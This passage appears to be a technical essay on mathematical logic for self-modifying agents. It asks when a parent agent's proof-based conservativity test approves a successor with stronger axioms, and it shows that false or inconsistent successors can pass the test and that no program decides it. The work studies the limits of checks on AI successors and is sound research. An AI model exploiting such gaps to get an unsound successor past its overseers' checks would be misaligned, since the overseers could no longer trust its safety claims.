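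To obtain a Π1 sentence, they replace the single expected utility with a sum over time steps. Each term is an expected utility between 0 and 1 multiplied by a discount factor, and the discount factors have a finite sum. The agent has to prove that the new action's total is at least the default's, but no finite calculation completes either sum.

The solution is to bound the part that remains. Let U(M) be the discounted utility of the new action up to step M, and V(N) that of the default up to step N. Let R(M) be the sum of all discount factors after step M. No utility exceeds 1, so the new action can gain at most R(M) after step M. The default cannot lose anything after step N, because no utility is negative. The comparison of the two totals is therefore equivalent to

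for all M and N, U(M) + R(M) ≥ V(N).

If the new action's total is at least the default's, this inequality holds for all M and N, because the left side is never below the new action's total and the right side is never above the default's. Conversely, if the inequality holds for all M and N, the new action's total is at least the default's, because as M and N grow, R(M) shrinks towards zero and the two sides approach the two totals.

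For example, let the discount factors be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose the new action yields a utility of 1/2 at every step and the default yields 3/4. After three steps, the new action has 0.4375 and can gain at most 0.125 more, so its total cannot exceed 0.5625. The default already has 0.65625, so three steps are enough to refute the claim that the new action is at least as good.

The rewriting requires the utilities and discount factors to be rational numbers that a program can compute, since comparing two fractions always takes finitely many steps. The sum of all the discount factors must also be rational and computable, so that the agent can calculate R(M) by subtracting the factors up to step M from the total. Without the total, adding up more factors would give only lower bounds on R(M), and the agent needs an upper bound.

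By the same method, the claim that a new action is "strictly better" is Σ1 rather than Π1 (an inference from their argument). If the new action's total utility is larger, then at some point the utility it has already accumulated exceeds the highest total the default could still reach, and a finite calculation can confirm this. The Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, so it would need a sentence that a test for Π1 sentences does not cover.

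### Claims outside Π1

Manna and Pnueli classify properties more finely than the division into safety and liveness allows, by how their definitions quantify over the finite beginnings of a run. If a program computes the run and can decide the relevant condition for each finite beginning, their classes correspond to forms of arithmetical sentences:

| Claim | Form | Class in Manna and Pnueli |
|---|---|---|
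| The pressure never exceeds 100. | Π1: for every x | Safety |
| The shutdown routine will finish. | Σ1: for some x | Guarantee |
| Every request is eventually answered. | Π2: for every x there is a y | Recurrence |
| From some step on, the pressure stays below 80. | Σ2: for some x, every y | Persistence |

If the shutdown routine finishes, a long enough run will confirm it. Observation may neither confirm nor refute the claim that every request is eventually answered, because an unanswered request may still be answered later, and a thousand answered requests do not guarantee an answer to the next. This claim has the same Π2 form as Goodstein's theorem.

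Some claims that contain the word "never" are not Π1. For example, "the plant never enters a state from which it cannot restart" means that for every step t, some finite series of commands after step t would restart the plant, which is a Π2 claim. "Do not destroy the world" would also be Π2 if "destroyed" meant "beyond any possible recovery", because a calculation that stops at time t might not reveal whether recovery is possible. This, too, is an inference from the form of the sentences. Fallenstein avoids the problem by assuming that destruction before time t is decidable.

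Secrecy policies can also fall outside Π1. Hamlen and colleagues describe a policy that forbids a program from discovering that a particular file exists. The program satisfies the policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. Checking this means comparing two possible runs, and if the comparison depends on whether each run ever halts, a violation may not show up in any finite observation. The policy is still easy to enforce by rewriting the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file.

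### Models and definitions that miss something

A safety claim can be a Π1 sentence and still fail to describe the real system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an agent inside its environment must rely on models that fit within that environment. Any such model leaves things out. The designers can treat outside influences as unpredictable inputs, like the sensor readings above, but only the influences they have thought of. If the program has no variable for fires, Safe(a) remains true even when a fire in the next room heats the real vessel until it bursts.

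Physical quantities need not be fractions. Suppose a program can calculate the pressure at each step to any desired precision but never exactly. "At or below 100" is suitable because a precise enough calculation would reveal any excess, so the claim for all steps remains Π1. "Strictly below 100" is unsuitable because, for each step, there must be a precision at which the calculation shows a gap below 100. The claim for all steps then has the form "for every x there is a y". If no program can even approximate the pressure, T may still define it, but a finite calculation may not expose a false safety claim.

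The definition of the bad event may also not match what the designers meant. Alpern and Schneider consider it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety or liveness is correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well defined. The same is true of a formal definition of any particular bad thing. If the vessel leaks poisonous gas into the room, its pressure stays low and Safe(a) holds at every step. Conservativity does not protect against this, because T and S can agree on every sentence about pressure while Γ contains no sentence about the air in the room.

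### What an agent loses if Γ contains only Π1 sentences

A controller that does nothing useful may satisfy every Π1 claim about the valve. Manna and Pnueli give a classic example of a specification that is incomplete in this way. It requires that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, but not that each process eventually gets its turn, so a system in which neither process ever gets a turn meets it.

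The omission is more serious if the successor's action rule relies on Σ1 facts. Suppose the successor may begin flushing the vessel only after proving that the flushing routine finishes, which is Σ1, and that the pressure never exceeds 100, which is Π1. If Γ contains only Π1 sentences, S can pass the test and still prove that the routine finishes when it actually runs forever. The test does cover the Π1 claim that if the routine finishes, it leaves the vessel empty. This is a partial correctness claim, which Lamport counts as a safety property.

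Designers could set a deadline. "The routine finishes within 1,000 steps" is decidable, and "every request gets an answer within 50 steps" is Π1. Hamlen and colleagues describe such deadlines as conservative approximations, because they reject programs that would finish a little later. Designers could also require the successor to prove its Σ1 facts in T (an inference, as is the rest of this comparison). Since T proves every true Σ1 sentence, the successor would lose no facts, but a proof in T might be as long as a record of the whole run.

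Designers could instead add Σ1 sentences to Γ. T proves all the true ones, so the larger test would reject additional successors only for proving false ones. T does not prove every true Π2 sentence, so if Γ includes Π2 sentences, the test can reject a successor for proving a true one, such as the sentence that every request gets an answer. If designers leave Π2 sentences out, the test will still reject any successor that proves a false one, provided that Γ contains the Σ1 sentences and T is Σ1-sound. Suppose S proves that every request gets an answer, but the controller ignores request 17 forever. S also proves that request 17 gets an answer. This Σ1 sentence is false, so T does not prove it, and S fails the test.

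## Which successors with stronger axioms pass the test, and which fail?

Let Γ be the class of all Π1 sentences, which includes Safe(a) for every setting a. Some successors pass because their new axioms concern objects so remote from whole numbers that the axioms imply nothing new about whole numbers. The best-known examples come from set theory.

### Axioms about infinite sets

Suppose the parent reasons from ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, and is considering a successor that adds choice. The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets with no elements in common, some set contains exactly one element from each. If ZF is consistent, it does not prove this axiom, so the successor's axioms are stronger. One concern is that the successor could use choice to prove a valve setting safe when ZF does not.

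Gödel's 1938 work rules this out. He built sets in stages, one for each ordinal, with each stage adding only the sets that a formula can define from the sets of earlier stages. A set is constructible if it appears at some stage. ZF proves that its own axioms remain true if we read "set" as "constructible set" throughout. The axiom of choice is also true on this reading, as is the axiom V=L, which states that every set is constructible.

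Now suppose that ZF plus V=L proves Safe(a).

1. Read "set" as "constructible set" in every line of the proof. The axioms become theorems of ZF, so ZF proves that Safe(a) is true in the constructible universe.
2. Every whole number is constructible, and sums and products are the same in the constructible universe as outside it. Safe(a) concerns only whole numbers, so ZF proves that it is true in the constructible universe if and only if it is true.
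3. ZF therefore proves Safe(a).

ZF plus V=L proves the axiom of choice, so the argument covers both successors. The argument does not use the Π1 form of Safe(a), so both pass for every Γ that contains only sentences about whole numbers.

### Sets of numbers and a truth predicate

The theory ACA0 adds variables for sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic, which has variables only for numbers. For each formula of arithmetic, ACA0 has an axiom stating that the numbers satisfying the formula form a set. The formula may mention sets already given, but it may not quantify over sets. By ACA0's one induction axiom, a set contains every number if it contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. A successor with this theory can reason about the set of all steps at which the pressure exceeds 100, or code a real number as a set.

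ACA0 proves no sentence of arithmetic that Peano arithmetic does not prove. Suppose Peano arithmetic does not prove φ. By Gödel's completeness theorem, some structure, which may have extra elements beyond the usual numbers, satisfies all the axioms of Peano arithmetic but not φ. We add to this structure exactly the sets of its elements that formulas of arithmetic define. ACA0's axioms about which sets exist then hold, because we can replace any such set mentioned in a formula with its definition. The induction axiom holds because Peano arithmetic already has induction for every formula of arithmetic. All of ACA0's axioms are therefore true in the structure while φ is false, so ACA0 does not prove φ.

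The successor no longer passes if it may also use induction for formulas that quantify over sets. It then proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is a Π1 sentence that Peano arithmetic does not prove.

Successors with an added truth predicate also pass or fail depending on their axioms. Because T cannot define truth for all its own sentences, designers may give the successor a new predicate "True" and, for each sentence φ of T, an axiom stating that φ is true if and only if φ. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019), in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth*, note that such theories are conservative over the original arithmetic, even if one repeats the step for the enlarged languages. For a single predicate, this holds because any proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms. The sentences in these axioms have some maximum complexity, and T has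 a formula that defines truth up to that complexity. Substituting that formula for "True" turns the proof into a proof in T.

But designers who add a truth predicate will probably want to use it to express trust in T. Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, says the most natural of several ways to express that a theory is trustworthy is to add a truth predicate and assert that every theorem of the theory is true. A successor with that axiom fails the test because it proves Con(T). It proves that 0 = 1 is not true, and the axiom then implies that T does not prove 0 = 1.

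### Upgrades that contradict each other

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. It follows from V=L, so by Gödel's argument, a successor that adds it to ZFC passes the test.

A successor that adds the negation of the continuum hypothesis also passes. The proof uses forcing, a method Paul Cohen introduced in 1963 to describe extensions of the universe of sets. ZFC proves that, in a suitable extension, the axioms of ZFC hold and the continuum hypothesis fails. The extension contains new sets of whole numbers but no new whole numbers, so sentences about whole numbers keep their truth values. If ZFC plus the negation of the continuum hypothesis proves Safe(a), then ZFC proves that Safe(a) holds in the extension, and therefore proves Safe(a).

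A theory that contains both axioms is inconsistent, so it proves that the wide-open valve is safe. We can infer from these theorems that a parent that tests each proposed axiom separately against ZFC could approve both and then give both to the same successor. To avoid this, the parent has to test the successor's whole theory instead of each addition separately.

The parent could safely build two successors, one with each axiom. Every safety claim that either proves is a theorem of ZFC, so if ZFC is consistent, neither will refute the other's safety theorems, and each can use them. But they cannot pool all their theorems, because a lemma about sets of real numbers from one, combined with a lemma from the other, could yield a contradiction, from which any safety claim can be derived.

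A parent that already uses ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis may build a successor that replaces the hypothesis with its negation, because the successor's safety theorems are all theorems of ZFC, which the parent's theory contains. The reverse replacement passes for the same reason. A successor that keeps the hypothesis and adds its negation fails.

### True axioms that fail

Like T plus Con(T), a sound successor fails if one of its new axioms is a sentence in Γ that T does not prove. Suppose that setting a is safe but T does not prove it, and that the designers find a proof from axioms they trust. If they give the successor Safe(a) as an axiom, it fails. A successor that passes may use stronger mathematics, but it can approve only valve settings that the parent could in principle have approved.

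Axioms about very large sets can also fail, even when they have no obvious connection with whole numbers. One example is the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The sets that appear below such a cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so a successor with this axiom proves Con(ZFC). A parent that uses ZFC must therefore reject that successor, though it may accept one that adds V=L instead. Whether an axiom is about numbers or infinite sets is thus a poor guide to whether a successor passes.

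T plus Con(T) is the weakest successor that can prove the parent's safety theorems true, since Con(T) is equivalent to reflection for Π1 sentences. A designer might also give the successor T's reflection principle for all sentences. A theorem of S. V. Goryachev shows how many new safety claims such a successor can prove.

The measure uses repeated statements of consistency. Let Con¹(T) be Con(T), and for each n ≥ 1 let Conⁿ⁺¹(T) be the claim that T plus Conⁿ(T) is consistent. Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, define the same sequence using the equivalent claim that T does not refute Conⁿ(T). Goryachev's theorem states that T plus the reflection principle for T proves the same Π1 sentences as T plus all the sentences Conⁿ(T).

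Reflection yields all of these sentences. Suppose the successor has already proved Con¹(T). By one instance of reflection, if T refutes Con¹(T), then Con¹(T) is false. Since Con¹(T) is true, T does not refute it, and this is Con²(T). The same step leads from Con²(T) to Con³(T), and so on.

For the converse, we must show that reflection yields no further Π1 sentences. Suppose T plus one instance of reflection, Prov_T(φ) → φ, proves Safe(a), where φ may be any sentence, however complex. We now reason in T plus Con(T) and suppose that Safe(a) is false.

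1. The instance must be false too, since otherwise Safe(a) would follow from it. An "if-then" statement is false only when its first part is true, so T proves φ.
2. If T proves φ, it also proves the instance, which has φ as its conclusion. So T proves Safe(a).
3. Safe(a) is a false Π1 sentence, so T proves its negation.
4. T is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts Con(T).

So T plus Con(T) proves Safe(a). With two instances, by the same reasoning, T proves at least one of them, so T plus the other instance proves Safe(a). By the result for one instance, T plus Con(T) then proves Safe(a). But T refutes Safe(a), so T refutes Con(T), which contradicts Con²(T). Each further instance requires one more step, and a proof that uses k instances yields no Π1 sentence beyond those that T plus Conᵏ(T) proves. Every proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many instances and the argument covers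 it.

We derived the consistency statements using reflection only for Σ1 sentences such as "Con¹(T) is false". This explains the result in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) that reflection for Σ1 sentences alone yields the same Π1 theorems as reflection for all sentences. A successor with reflection only for safety claims gets just one step beyond T, to Con¹(T), while one with reflection only for claims that something eventually happens proves every statement in the sequence.

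*Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency* (Beklemishev, 1995) extends the comparison to repeated reflection. Let ω be the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. For suitable ways of naming ordinals, adding reflection α times proves the same Π1 sentences as adding consistency ω^α times. Goryachev's theorem is the case α = 1. If designers add reflection for T and then reflection for the resulting theory, they get the same Π1 theorems as from ω² consistency steps, which form an infinite sequence of infinite sequences.

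A parent that already has all the consistency statements can therefore approve the reflection principle for T. Let T* be T plus Con¹(T), Con²(T), Con³(T) and so on. T plus reflection for T passes the test over T*, although it fails over T. It also proves something that T* cannot, provided that everything T proves is true. Let A be the Π1 sentence "all of Con¹(T), Con²(T), ... are true". If T* proved every Σ1 instance of reflection, then so would T plus A. One of these instances is "if T refutes A, then A is false". T plus A would therefore prove that T does not refute A, and hence that T plus A is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

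*Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra* (Beklemishev, 2023) treats results of this kind as an approach to Hilbert's conservativity programme. The approach is to find how many consistency or reflection steps a weak theory needs in order to prove the same sentences of a chosen class as a strong theory. A parent would learn more from this count than from a pass or fail (an inference), because the count would measure how far a rejected successor goes beyond the parent's own safety theorems.

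The test excludes every true safety claim that the parent cannot prove. Alan Turing showed that repeatedly adding consistency statements to Peano arithmetic, through the ordinals, eventually proves every true Π1 sentence. The 2024 paper *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* gives Solomon Feferman's more exact version, that repeated consistency or repeated reflection of the kind discussed here proves exactly what Peano arithmetic proves together with all true Π1 sentences. But this is not a practical method for finding safe settings. How much the later stages prove depends on how the infinite ordinals are described in the theory, and choosing a description that yields Safe(a) may require already knowing that Safe(a) is true.

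### A false axiom that passes

Logicians usually credit Kreisel with the result that T plus ¬Con(T) passes the test. Blanck, whose corollary implies this result, notes that Kreisel's original argument is simpler.

Let π be any Π1 sentence that T plus ¬Con(T) proves. To show that T proves π, we examine the theory T plus ¬π.

1. T plus ¬π proves Con(T). By assumption, T proves "if T is inconsistent, then π", which is equivalent to "if π is false, then T is consistent".
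2. T plus ¬π proves Prov_T(¬π). The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1, so this follows from provable Σ1-completeness.
3. T plus ¬π proves its own consistency. If T plus ¬π were inconsistent, T would prove π. By line 2, T also proves ¬π, so T would be inconsistent, contrary to line 1. These are elementary facts about proofs, so T plus ¬π can carry out the argument itself.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T plus ¬π is inconsistent. So T proves π.

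Löb's theorem, which also prevents the parent from proving a sound successor reliable, gives the same conclusion by a shorter route. Reason in T and suppose that T proves π. If π were false, T would also prove ¬π and would be inconsistent. But by assumption, the inconsistency of T implies π, so π is true either way. This shows that T proves Prov_T(π) → π. By Löb's theorem, T then proves π, so this false successor passes the test.

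Suppose the controller runs a background program that lists all proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1, and the relief valve opens exactly when this program halts. Such a successor proves that the valve will eventually open. But if T is consistent, the program never halts and the valve never opens.

The successor proves that the program halts at some step, yet for any particular number of steps, say a million, it can prove by calculation that the program is still running. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. The successor never reaches a contradiction, because no single proof can go through all the infinitely many steps.

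This also helps explain why the false axiom yields no new safety theorem. If the pressure is rising, the successor can prove Safe(a) from the opening of the relief valve only if the valve opens before the pressure passes 100, and the axiom sets no such deadline. But if the action rule lets the successor start a process that depends on the valve opening eventually, the successor may start it and wait forever.

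The successor is also wrong about its parent. It proves that T proves every sentence, including "the wide-open valve is safe". If it has to predict what another agent that reasons from T will do, it may conclude that the other agent can justify any action at all. (Like the valve examples, this is an inference from the theorem.)

A successor can pass the test even if it contradicts one of the parent's Π1 theorems. A parent that reasons from T plus Con(T) proves that the background program never halts. Suppose its successor drops Con(T) and reasons from T plus ¬Con(T) instead. Every Π1 sentence that this successor proves is a theorem of T, and so a theorem of the parent's theory. The successor therefore passes. It also proves that the program halts, but the test does not detect this false claim because the claim is Σ1.

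### Adding Σ1 sentences to Γ

If Γ also includes Σ1 sentences, T plus ¬Con(T) fails whenever T is Σ1-sound, because the added axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, which a Σ1-sound theory does not prove. If T already proves ¬Con(T), the axiom adds nothing and the successor passes, but T has the same defect.

T plus Con(T) still fails because Con(T) is still in Γ, but if T is Σ1-sound, the successor proves no new Σ1 sentences. Suppose T plus Con(T) proves a Σ1 sentence σ, such as "the shutdown routine finishes". Then T proves "either T is inconsistent or σ". This is also a Σ1 sentence, since a search can look for a contradiction and for an example of σ at the same time, so it is true by Σ1-soundness. Since T is consistent, σ must be true, and T therefore proves σ. *Some Problems in Logic* (2019) gives the general rule that if T is Σ1-sound, adding a Π1 axiom yields no new Σ1 theorems exactly when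 the axiom is true.

The verdicts on these two successors are therefore reversed if Γ contains only Σ1 sentences, so T plus Con(T) passes and T plus ¬Con(T) fails. If T is Σ1-sound, a successor passes this Σ1 test exactly when it is Σ1-sound itself, because T proves all the true Σ1 sentences and none of the false ones. A Σ1-sound theory is consistent, so its Π1 theorems are true. A successor that passes may prove safety claims that the parent cannot, but all of them will be true. Designers who trust T to be Σ1-sound could leave Π1 sentences out of Γ and accept more successors without accepting any false safety theorem (an inference). The Σ1 test would be less useful to the parent, which may be unable to prove in T that these additional successors pass.

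A false axiom can still pass if Γ contains both Σ1 and Π1 sentences. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) prove in *Doubly partially conservative sentences* that, even when Γ also includes all combinations of these sentences with "and", "or" and "not", there is always a sentence D about whole numbers such that T plus D and T plus ¬D both pass. Either D or ¬D is false, so one of these upgrades adds a false axiom. Conflicting upgrades can therefore pass even when every axiom is about whole numbers rather than infinite sets.

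The construction compares the sizes of proofs, as Rosser's variant of provability does. Let us call a proof in T "well-founded in fact" if its only extra premises are true Σ1 and Π1 sentences. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that T proves equivalent to

"some number codes a proof of ¬D that is well-founded in fact, and no smaller number codes such a proof of D".

Suppose that T plus D proves Safe(a). Then T also proves "if Safe(a) is false, then ¬D". We reason in T and suppose that Safe(a) is false.

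1. "Safe(a) is false" is a true Σ1 sentence, and ¬D follows from it. So some particular number p codes a proof of ¬D that is well-founded in fact.
2. If some number below p codes such a proof of D, then D is true, because T can check these finitely many proofs one at a time and see that each conclusion follows from its premises.
3. If no number below p codes such a proof, then D is true by its own definition.
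4. D is therefore true in both cases. But ¬D followed from the falsity of Safe(a), which is a contradiction.

So T proves Safe(a). Nearly the same argument works for ¬D, and for the other sentences in Γ.

If everything T proves is true, then D is false, because if D were true, its negation would be provable from true premises and so would also be true. T plus D is therefore a false successor that passes the enlarged test. D is a Σ2 sentence, one level above ¬Con(T) in the arithmetical hierarchy, and has the same form as "from some step on, the pressure stays below 80". So even if a successor passes the enlarged test, the designers cannot rely on its claims that the plant will eventually settle into a stable state.

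Such conflicts need sentences at least as complicated as D. As Kogure and Kurahashi report, Per Lindström showed that a combination of Σ1 sentences and its negation cannot both pass the Π1 test. The simplest case is a single Π1 axiom. If it passes, T must already prove it, because the successor does, and so its negation contradicts T.

The following table gives the verdicts. It assumes that T, ZF and ZFC prove only true sentences about whole numbers.

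| Parent's theory | Successor's theory | Γ = Π1 | Γ = Π1 and Σ1 | Sound about whole numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZF | ZF plus choice or V=L | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Peano arithmetic | ACA0 | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| ZFC | ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| ZFC | ZFC plus its negation | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| ZFC | ZFC plus both | Fails | Fails | No |
| T | T plus Con(T) | Fails | Fails | Yes |
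| T | T plus reflection for T | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| T | T plus ¬Con(T) | Passes | Fails | No |
| T | T plus D | Passes | Passes | No |
| T | T plus ¬D | Passes | Passes | Yes |

Adding Σ2 and Π2 sentences to Γ would exclude D, but another false axiom would still pass the test, because the theorem of Kogure and Kurahashi holds at every level of the hierarchy. In *Partially conservative extensions of arithmetic*, Guaspari (1979) asked more generally when a sentence from one class can be unprovable in T and still yield no new theorems in another class. He found, roughly, that such sentences exist except where they obviously cannot, as when the sentence itself belongs to the class that the test covers.

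Designers could stop this sequence by letting Γ contain every sentence in the language of arithmetic. V=L, ACA0, the continuum hypothesis and its negation would still pass, since adding any of them proves no new sentences of this kind. But if T and S are both theories in that language, S would pass only if it proved nothing that T does not.

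## Can the parent check that a successor is conservative?

Logicians reached the verdicts in the table above by proving a separate theorem about each successor. A parent choosing among many possible successors needs a method that works for any of them.

The test requires that for every proof in S of a sentence in Γ, there is a proof in T of the same sentence. This is a Π2 claim, like "every request is eventually answered", whereas a single safety claim such as Safe(a) can be refuted by one counterexample. The requirement is still Π2 when Γ contains only Π1 sentences, because the choice of Γ only determines which proofs in S need a matching proof in T, and a computer can check that from a proof's last line.

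A tester could go through the proofs in S one by one and, whenever one ends in a Π1 sentence, search T for a proof of that sentence. If S is conservative, every search succeeds, but there is always another proof to check. If S is not conservative, some search never ends, and the tester cannot tell it apart from a search for a very long proof. So the tester never reaches a verdict. Testing S for consistency is easier, because a search through its proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. Boolos (1985) recalls in *1-Consistency and the Diamond* that the set of sentences consistent with Peano arithmetic is Π1-complete, so membership in the set is a Π1 question, and a computer can translate every other Π1 question into one about membership.

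According to Kogure and Kurahashi, a new axiom passes the Π1 test exactly when it is consistent with every set of Σ1 sentences that is consistent with T. It fails if it rules out some event that T leaves open. For example, Con(T) fails because it rules out the discovery of a contradiction in T.

An inference from Gödel's second theorem is that, if T is consistent, the parent can never prove in T that a successor fails, although it may be able to prove in T that one passes. A successor fails only by proving a sentence that T does not prove, and a theory that leaves any sentence unproved is consistent. A proof in T that a successor fails would therefore yield a proof in T of Con(T), which the theorem rules out if T is consistent. At best the parent can prove a conditional, such as "if T is consistent, then T plus Con(T) fails".

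### No program decides the test

Hájek (1972) asked how difficult it is to determine which sentences one can add to ZF so that ZF can still interpret the extended theory. (Interpretation, explained below, amounts to the Π1 test for theories like ZF and Peano arithmetic.) Solovay (1976), in *On Interpretability in Peano Arithmetic*, an unpublished letter to Hájek, proved that for Peano arithmetic the set of such sentences is Π2-complete. Per Lindström independently found a different proof in 1979. Hájek (1987), in *Partial conservativity revisited*, gives the result for conservativity over every class Σn and Πn, and for any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and induction for Σ1 formulas. Towsner (2013), in *On Maximum Conservative Extensions*, reaches the same conclusion for theories that also have variables for sets of numbers.

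Π2-completeness means that a program able to decide the test could also decide every other Π2 question, including whether a given controller answers every request. A method of Lindström's that Hájek uses leads to a short construction. From the controller's code, we can build an axiom E such that T plus E passes exactly when the controller answers every request. Let T contain Peano arithmetic. For each request m, the diagonal lemma supplies a Π1 sentence R(m) that T proves equivalent to

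"for every q, if q codes a proof of R(m) in T, then the controller answers request m within q steps".

T proves R(m) if and only if the controller answers request m. Suppose the controller answers at step 70. Every q from 70 upwards then meets the condition, so only the numbers from 0 to 69 remain to be checked. If none of them codes a proof of R(m), T can verify this by calculation and so proves R(m). If one of them does, T proves R(m) anyway. Now suppose the controller never answers but some q codes a proof of R(m). T can calculate that q codes this proof and that the controller has not answered within q steps. T then refutes R(m) as well as proving it, so T is inconsistent.

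We now combine all these sentences into one axiom. Let us call a proof in T "fact-based" if its only extra premise is a true Σ1 sentence. Let E be a sentence that T proves equivalent to

"some number p codes a fact-based proof of ¬E, and R(m) is true for every m up to p".

1. T plus E proves every R(m), for example R(7). If p is at least 7, then R(7) is among the sentences that E declares true. If p is below 7, T can go through the possible proofs one at a time and derive ¬E from the true premise, which contradicts E.
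2. T plus E proves no other Π1 sentences, apart from those that already follow from T and the sentences R(m). Suppose T plus E proves Safe(a). Reason in T and assume that Safe(a) is false. This is a true Σ1 sentence from which ¬E follows, so a particular number p codes a fact-based proof of ¬E. Given R(0) to R(p), E is then true, which is a contradiction. So T together with R(0) to R(p) proves Safe(a).

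If the controller answers every request, T already proves every R(m), and T plus E passes. If it never answers request 7, T plus E proves R(7), which T does not prove, so T plus E fails.

Even with a hypothetical device that could tell whether any given program halts, the parent could not recognise every successor that passes the test. The device would let it find out whether Safe(a) is true and whether S is consistent. The parent could also eventually recognise every successor that fails, by checking for each Π1 theorem of S whether a search for a proof in T ever halts.

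The parent might settle for a program that approves every axiom that passes, at the price of approving some that do not. Hájek includes a theorem that rules out even this compromise: any such program also approves some axiom that T refutes, and so approves an inconsistent successor. To see why, take any program that approves axioms, and let F be a sentence that T proves equivalent to

"some number p codes a fact-based proof of ¬F, and the program has not approved F within p steps".

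Suppose the program approves F at step 900. If F were true, p would have to be below 900, so T can again check the possible proofs one at a time and derive ¬F. The program has therefore approved an inconsistent successor. Now suppose the program never approves F. If T plus F proves Safe(a), we reason in T as before. Assuming that Safe(a) is false, we obtain a particular p that codes a fact-based proof of ¬F. T can calculate that the program has not approved F within p steps, so F is true, a contradiction. Hence T proves Safe(a), so F passes and the program has failed to approve it.

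### Testing a successor a few axioms at a time

Restricting Γ to Π1 sentences lets the parent split the test into parts, although the test is still undecidable. Let S|n be the fragment of S that contains only its first n axioms. Suppose that T contains Peano arithmetic and that S extends T in the language of arithmetic. Then S is Π1-conservative over T if and only if, for every n, T proves Con(S|n). Hájek credits the result to Steven Orey, Guaspari and himself. Blanck also credits Lindström and proves a version for theories with less induction. This version limits the size of the proofs instead of the number of axioms.

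The theorem uses the fact that Peano arithmetic, like every extension of it in the same language, proves the consistency of each of its own finite fragments. As in the argument about added truth predicates, a formula of arithmetic can define truth up to the complexity of any finite set of axioms. After we rearrange proofs to avoid more complicated formulas, induction on their length shows that everything the fragment proves is true, so the fragment does not prove 0 = 1. Larger fragments need new truth formulas, so the theory cannot combine these separate proofs into a proof of its own consistency.

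Both directions are now short.

1. Suppose S is Π1-conservative over T. Since S extends Peano arithmetic, it proves Con(S|n) for every n. These are Π1 sentences, so T proves them too.
2. Suppose T proves Con(S|n) for every n, and S proves Safe(a). That proof uses only finitely many axioms, so some S|n contains all of them together with basic arithmetic. T proves Con(S|n), so by Hilbert's argument, applied to this fragment, it proves Safe(a).

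Hilbert needed to prove the consistency of the whole ideal theory, which Gödel's theorem rules out. For conservativity, it is enough to prove the consistency of the axioms used in each proof. But even this can fail for a very small set of axioms. If T proved that basic arithmetic plus the single axiom Con(T) is consistent, then by Hilbert's argument T would prove Con(T), which it cannot do if it is consistent.

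The condition "for every n, there is a proof of Con(S|n)" is still a Π2 claim, so the parent cannot finish checking it. But if S meets the condition, the parent will eventually find a proof of Con(S|n) for any n it chooses. It can then build a successor restricted to the n axioms in S|n and allow the successor more axioms as the parent finds more proofs (an inference from the theorem).

The theorem also needs S to have induction for every formula in its language. ACA0 lacks this induction. Hájek (1981), in *On interpretability in theories containing arithmetic. II*, notes that ACA0 has a finite axiomatization, so the whole theory is one of its own finite fragments. ACA0 is conservative over Peano arithmetic, but Peano arithmetic does not prove ACA0 consistent, because it would then prove its own consistency.

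### Interpreting the successor inside the parent's theory

An interpretation of S in T translates every sentence of S into the language of T in such a way that T proves the translation of every axiom of S. The translation specifies which objects of T serve as S's numbers and which operations serve as addition and multiplication. For example, reading "set" as "constructible set" interprets ZF plus V=L in ZF.

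For the theories covered by the fragment theorem, T interprets S exactly when S is Π1-conservative over T. For one direction, suppose T interprets S. T needs only finitely many of its own axioms to prove the translations of the axioms in S|n. T proves that this finite fragment of itself is consistent, and a contradiction in S|n would translate into a contradiction in the fragment, so T proves Con(S|n).

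For the other direction, Solomon Feferman devised a cautious way of describing S in 1960. A sentence counts as an axiom only if it is an axiom of S and the axioms of S up to and including it are jointly consistent. T proves that the theory described this way is consistent, because a contradiction would use finitely many axioms, and the last of them counts only if all the axioms up to it are consistent. If T also proves each Con(S|n), it proves that every particular axiom of S counts. T can then carry out the proof of Gödel's completeness theorem, which turns a consistent theory into a structure that satisfies it. The formulas that define this structure form the interpretation.

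This helps explain the success of T plus ¬Con(T). T can define a structure whose "numbers" include one that codes a proof of a contradiction in T. By induction, T proves that this structure begins with a copy of the ordinary numbers, and the number coding the proof comes after all of them. If the pressure stays at or below 100 at every step in the structure, it does so at every ordinary step too, which is why Π1 theorems carry over.

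Without full induction, interpretability and Π1-conservativity are not equivalent. Because ACA0 needs only finitely many axioms, a computer can list every sentence φ for which ACA0 interprets ACA0 plus φ, by searching for the translation and the finitely many proofs it requires. A parent that reasons from ACA0 could use this search as a test, but it would accept some successors that are not Π1-conservative. Hájek reports that Solovay found a Π1 sentence that ACA0 cannot prove, although ACA0 interprets the theory obtained by adding it. A successor with this axiom fails the Π1 test because it proves a Π1 sentence that the parent cannot. The translated numbers may be only an initial part of the parent's numbers, so a claim that holds for all of them may fail for a larger number. In the 1987 paper, Hájek also describes a Σ1 axiom that passes the Π1 test over ACA0 even though ACA0 does not interpret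 the enlarged theory.

### Certificates

No program decides the test, but the parent can require a certificate, which is a proof in T that S is Γ-conservative over T. The parent can check a certificate in finite time, regardless of who found it. Several of the successors above have certificates, because Gödel's argument about constructible sets can be formalized in ZF, and the argument from Löb's theorem for T plus ¬Con(T) can be formalized in T.

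A certificate is reliable if T is Σ1-sound. Suppose T proves that S passes the test, and S proves Safe(a). Then T proves the Σ1 sentence "T proves Safe(a)", which must be true because T is Σ1-sound. If T is not Σ1-sound, certificates may be worthless. For example, a theory that proves its own inconsistency also proves that it proves every sentence, so it supplies a certificate for every successor.

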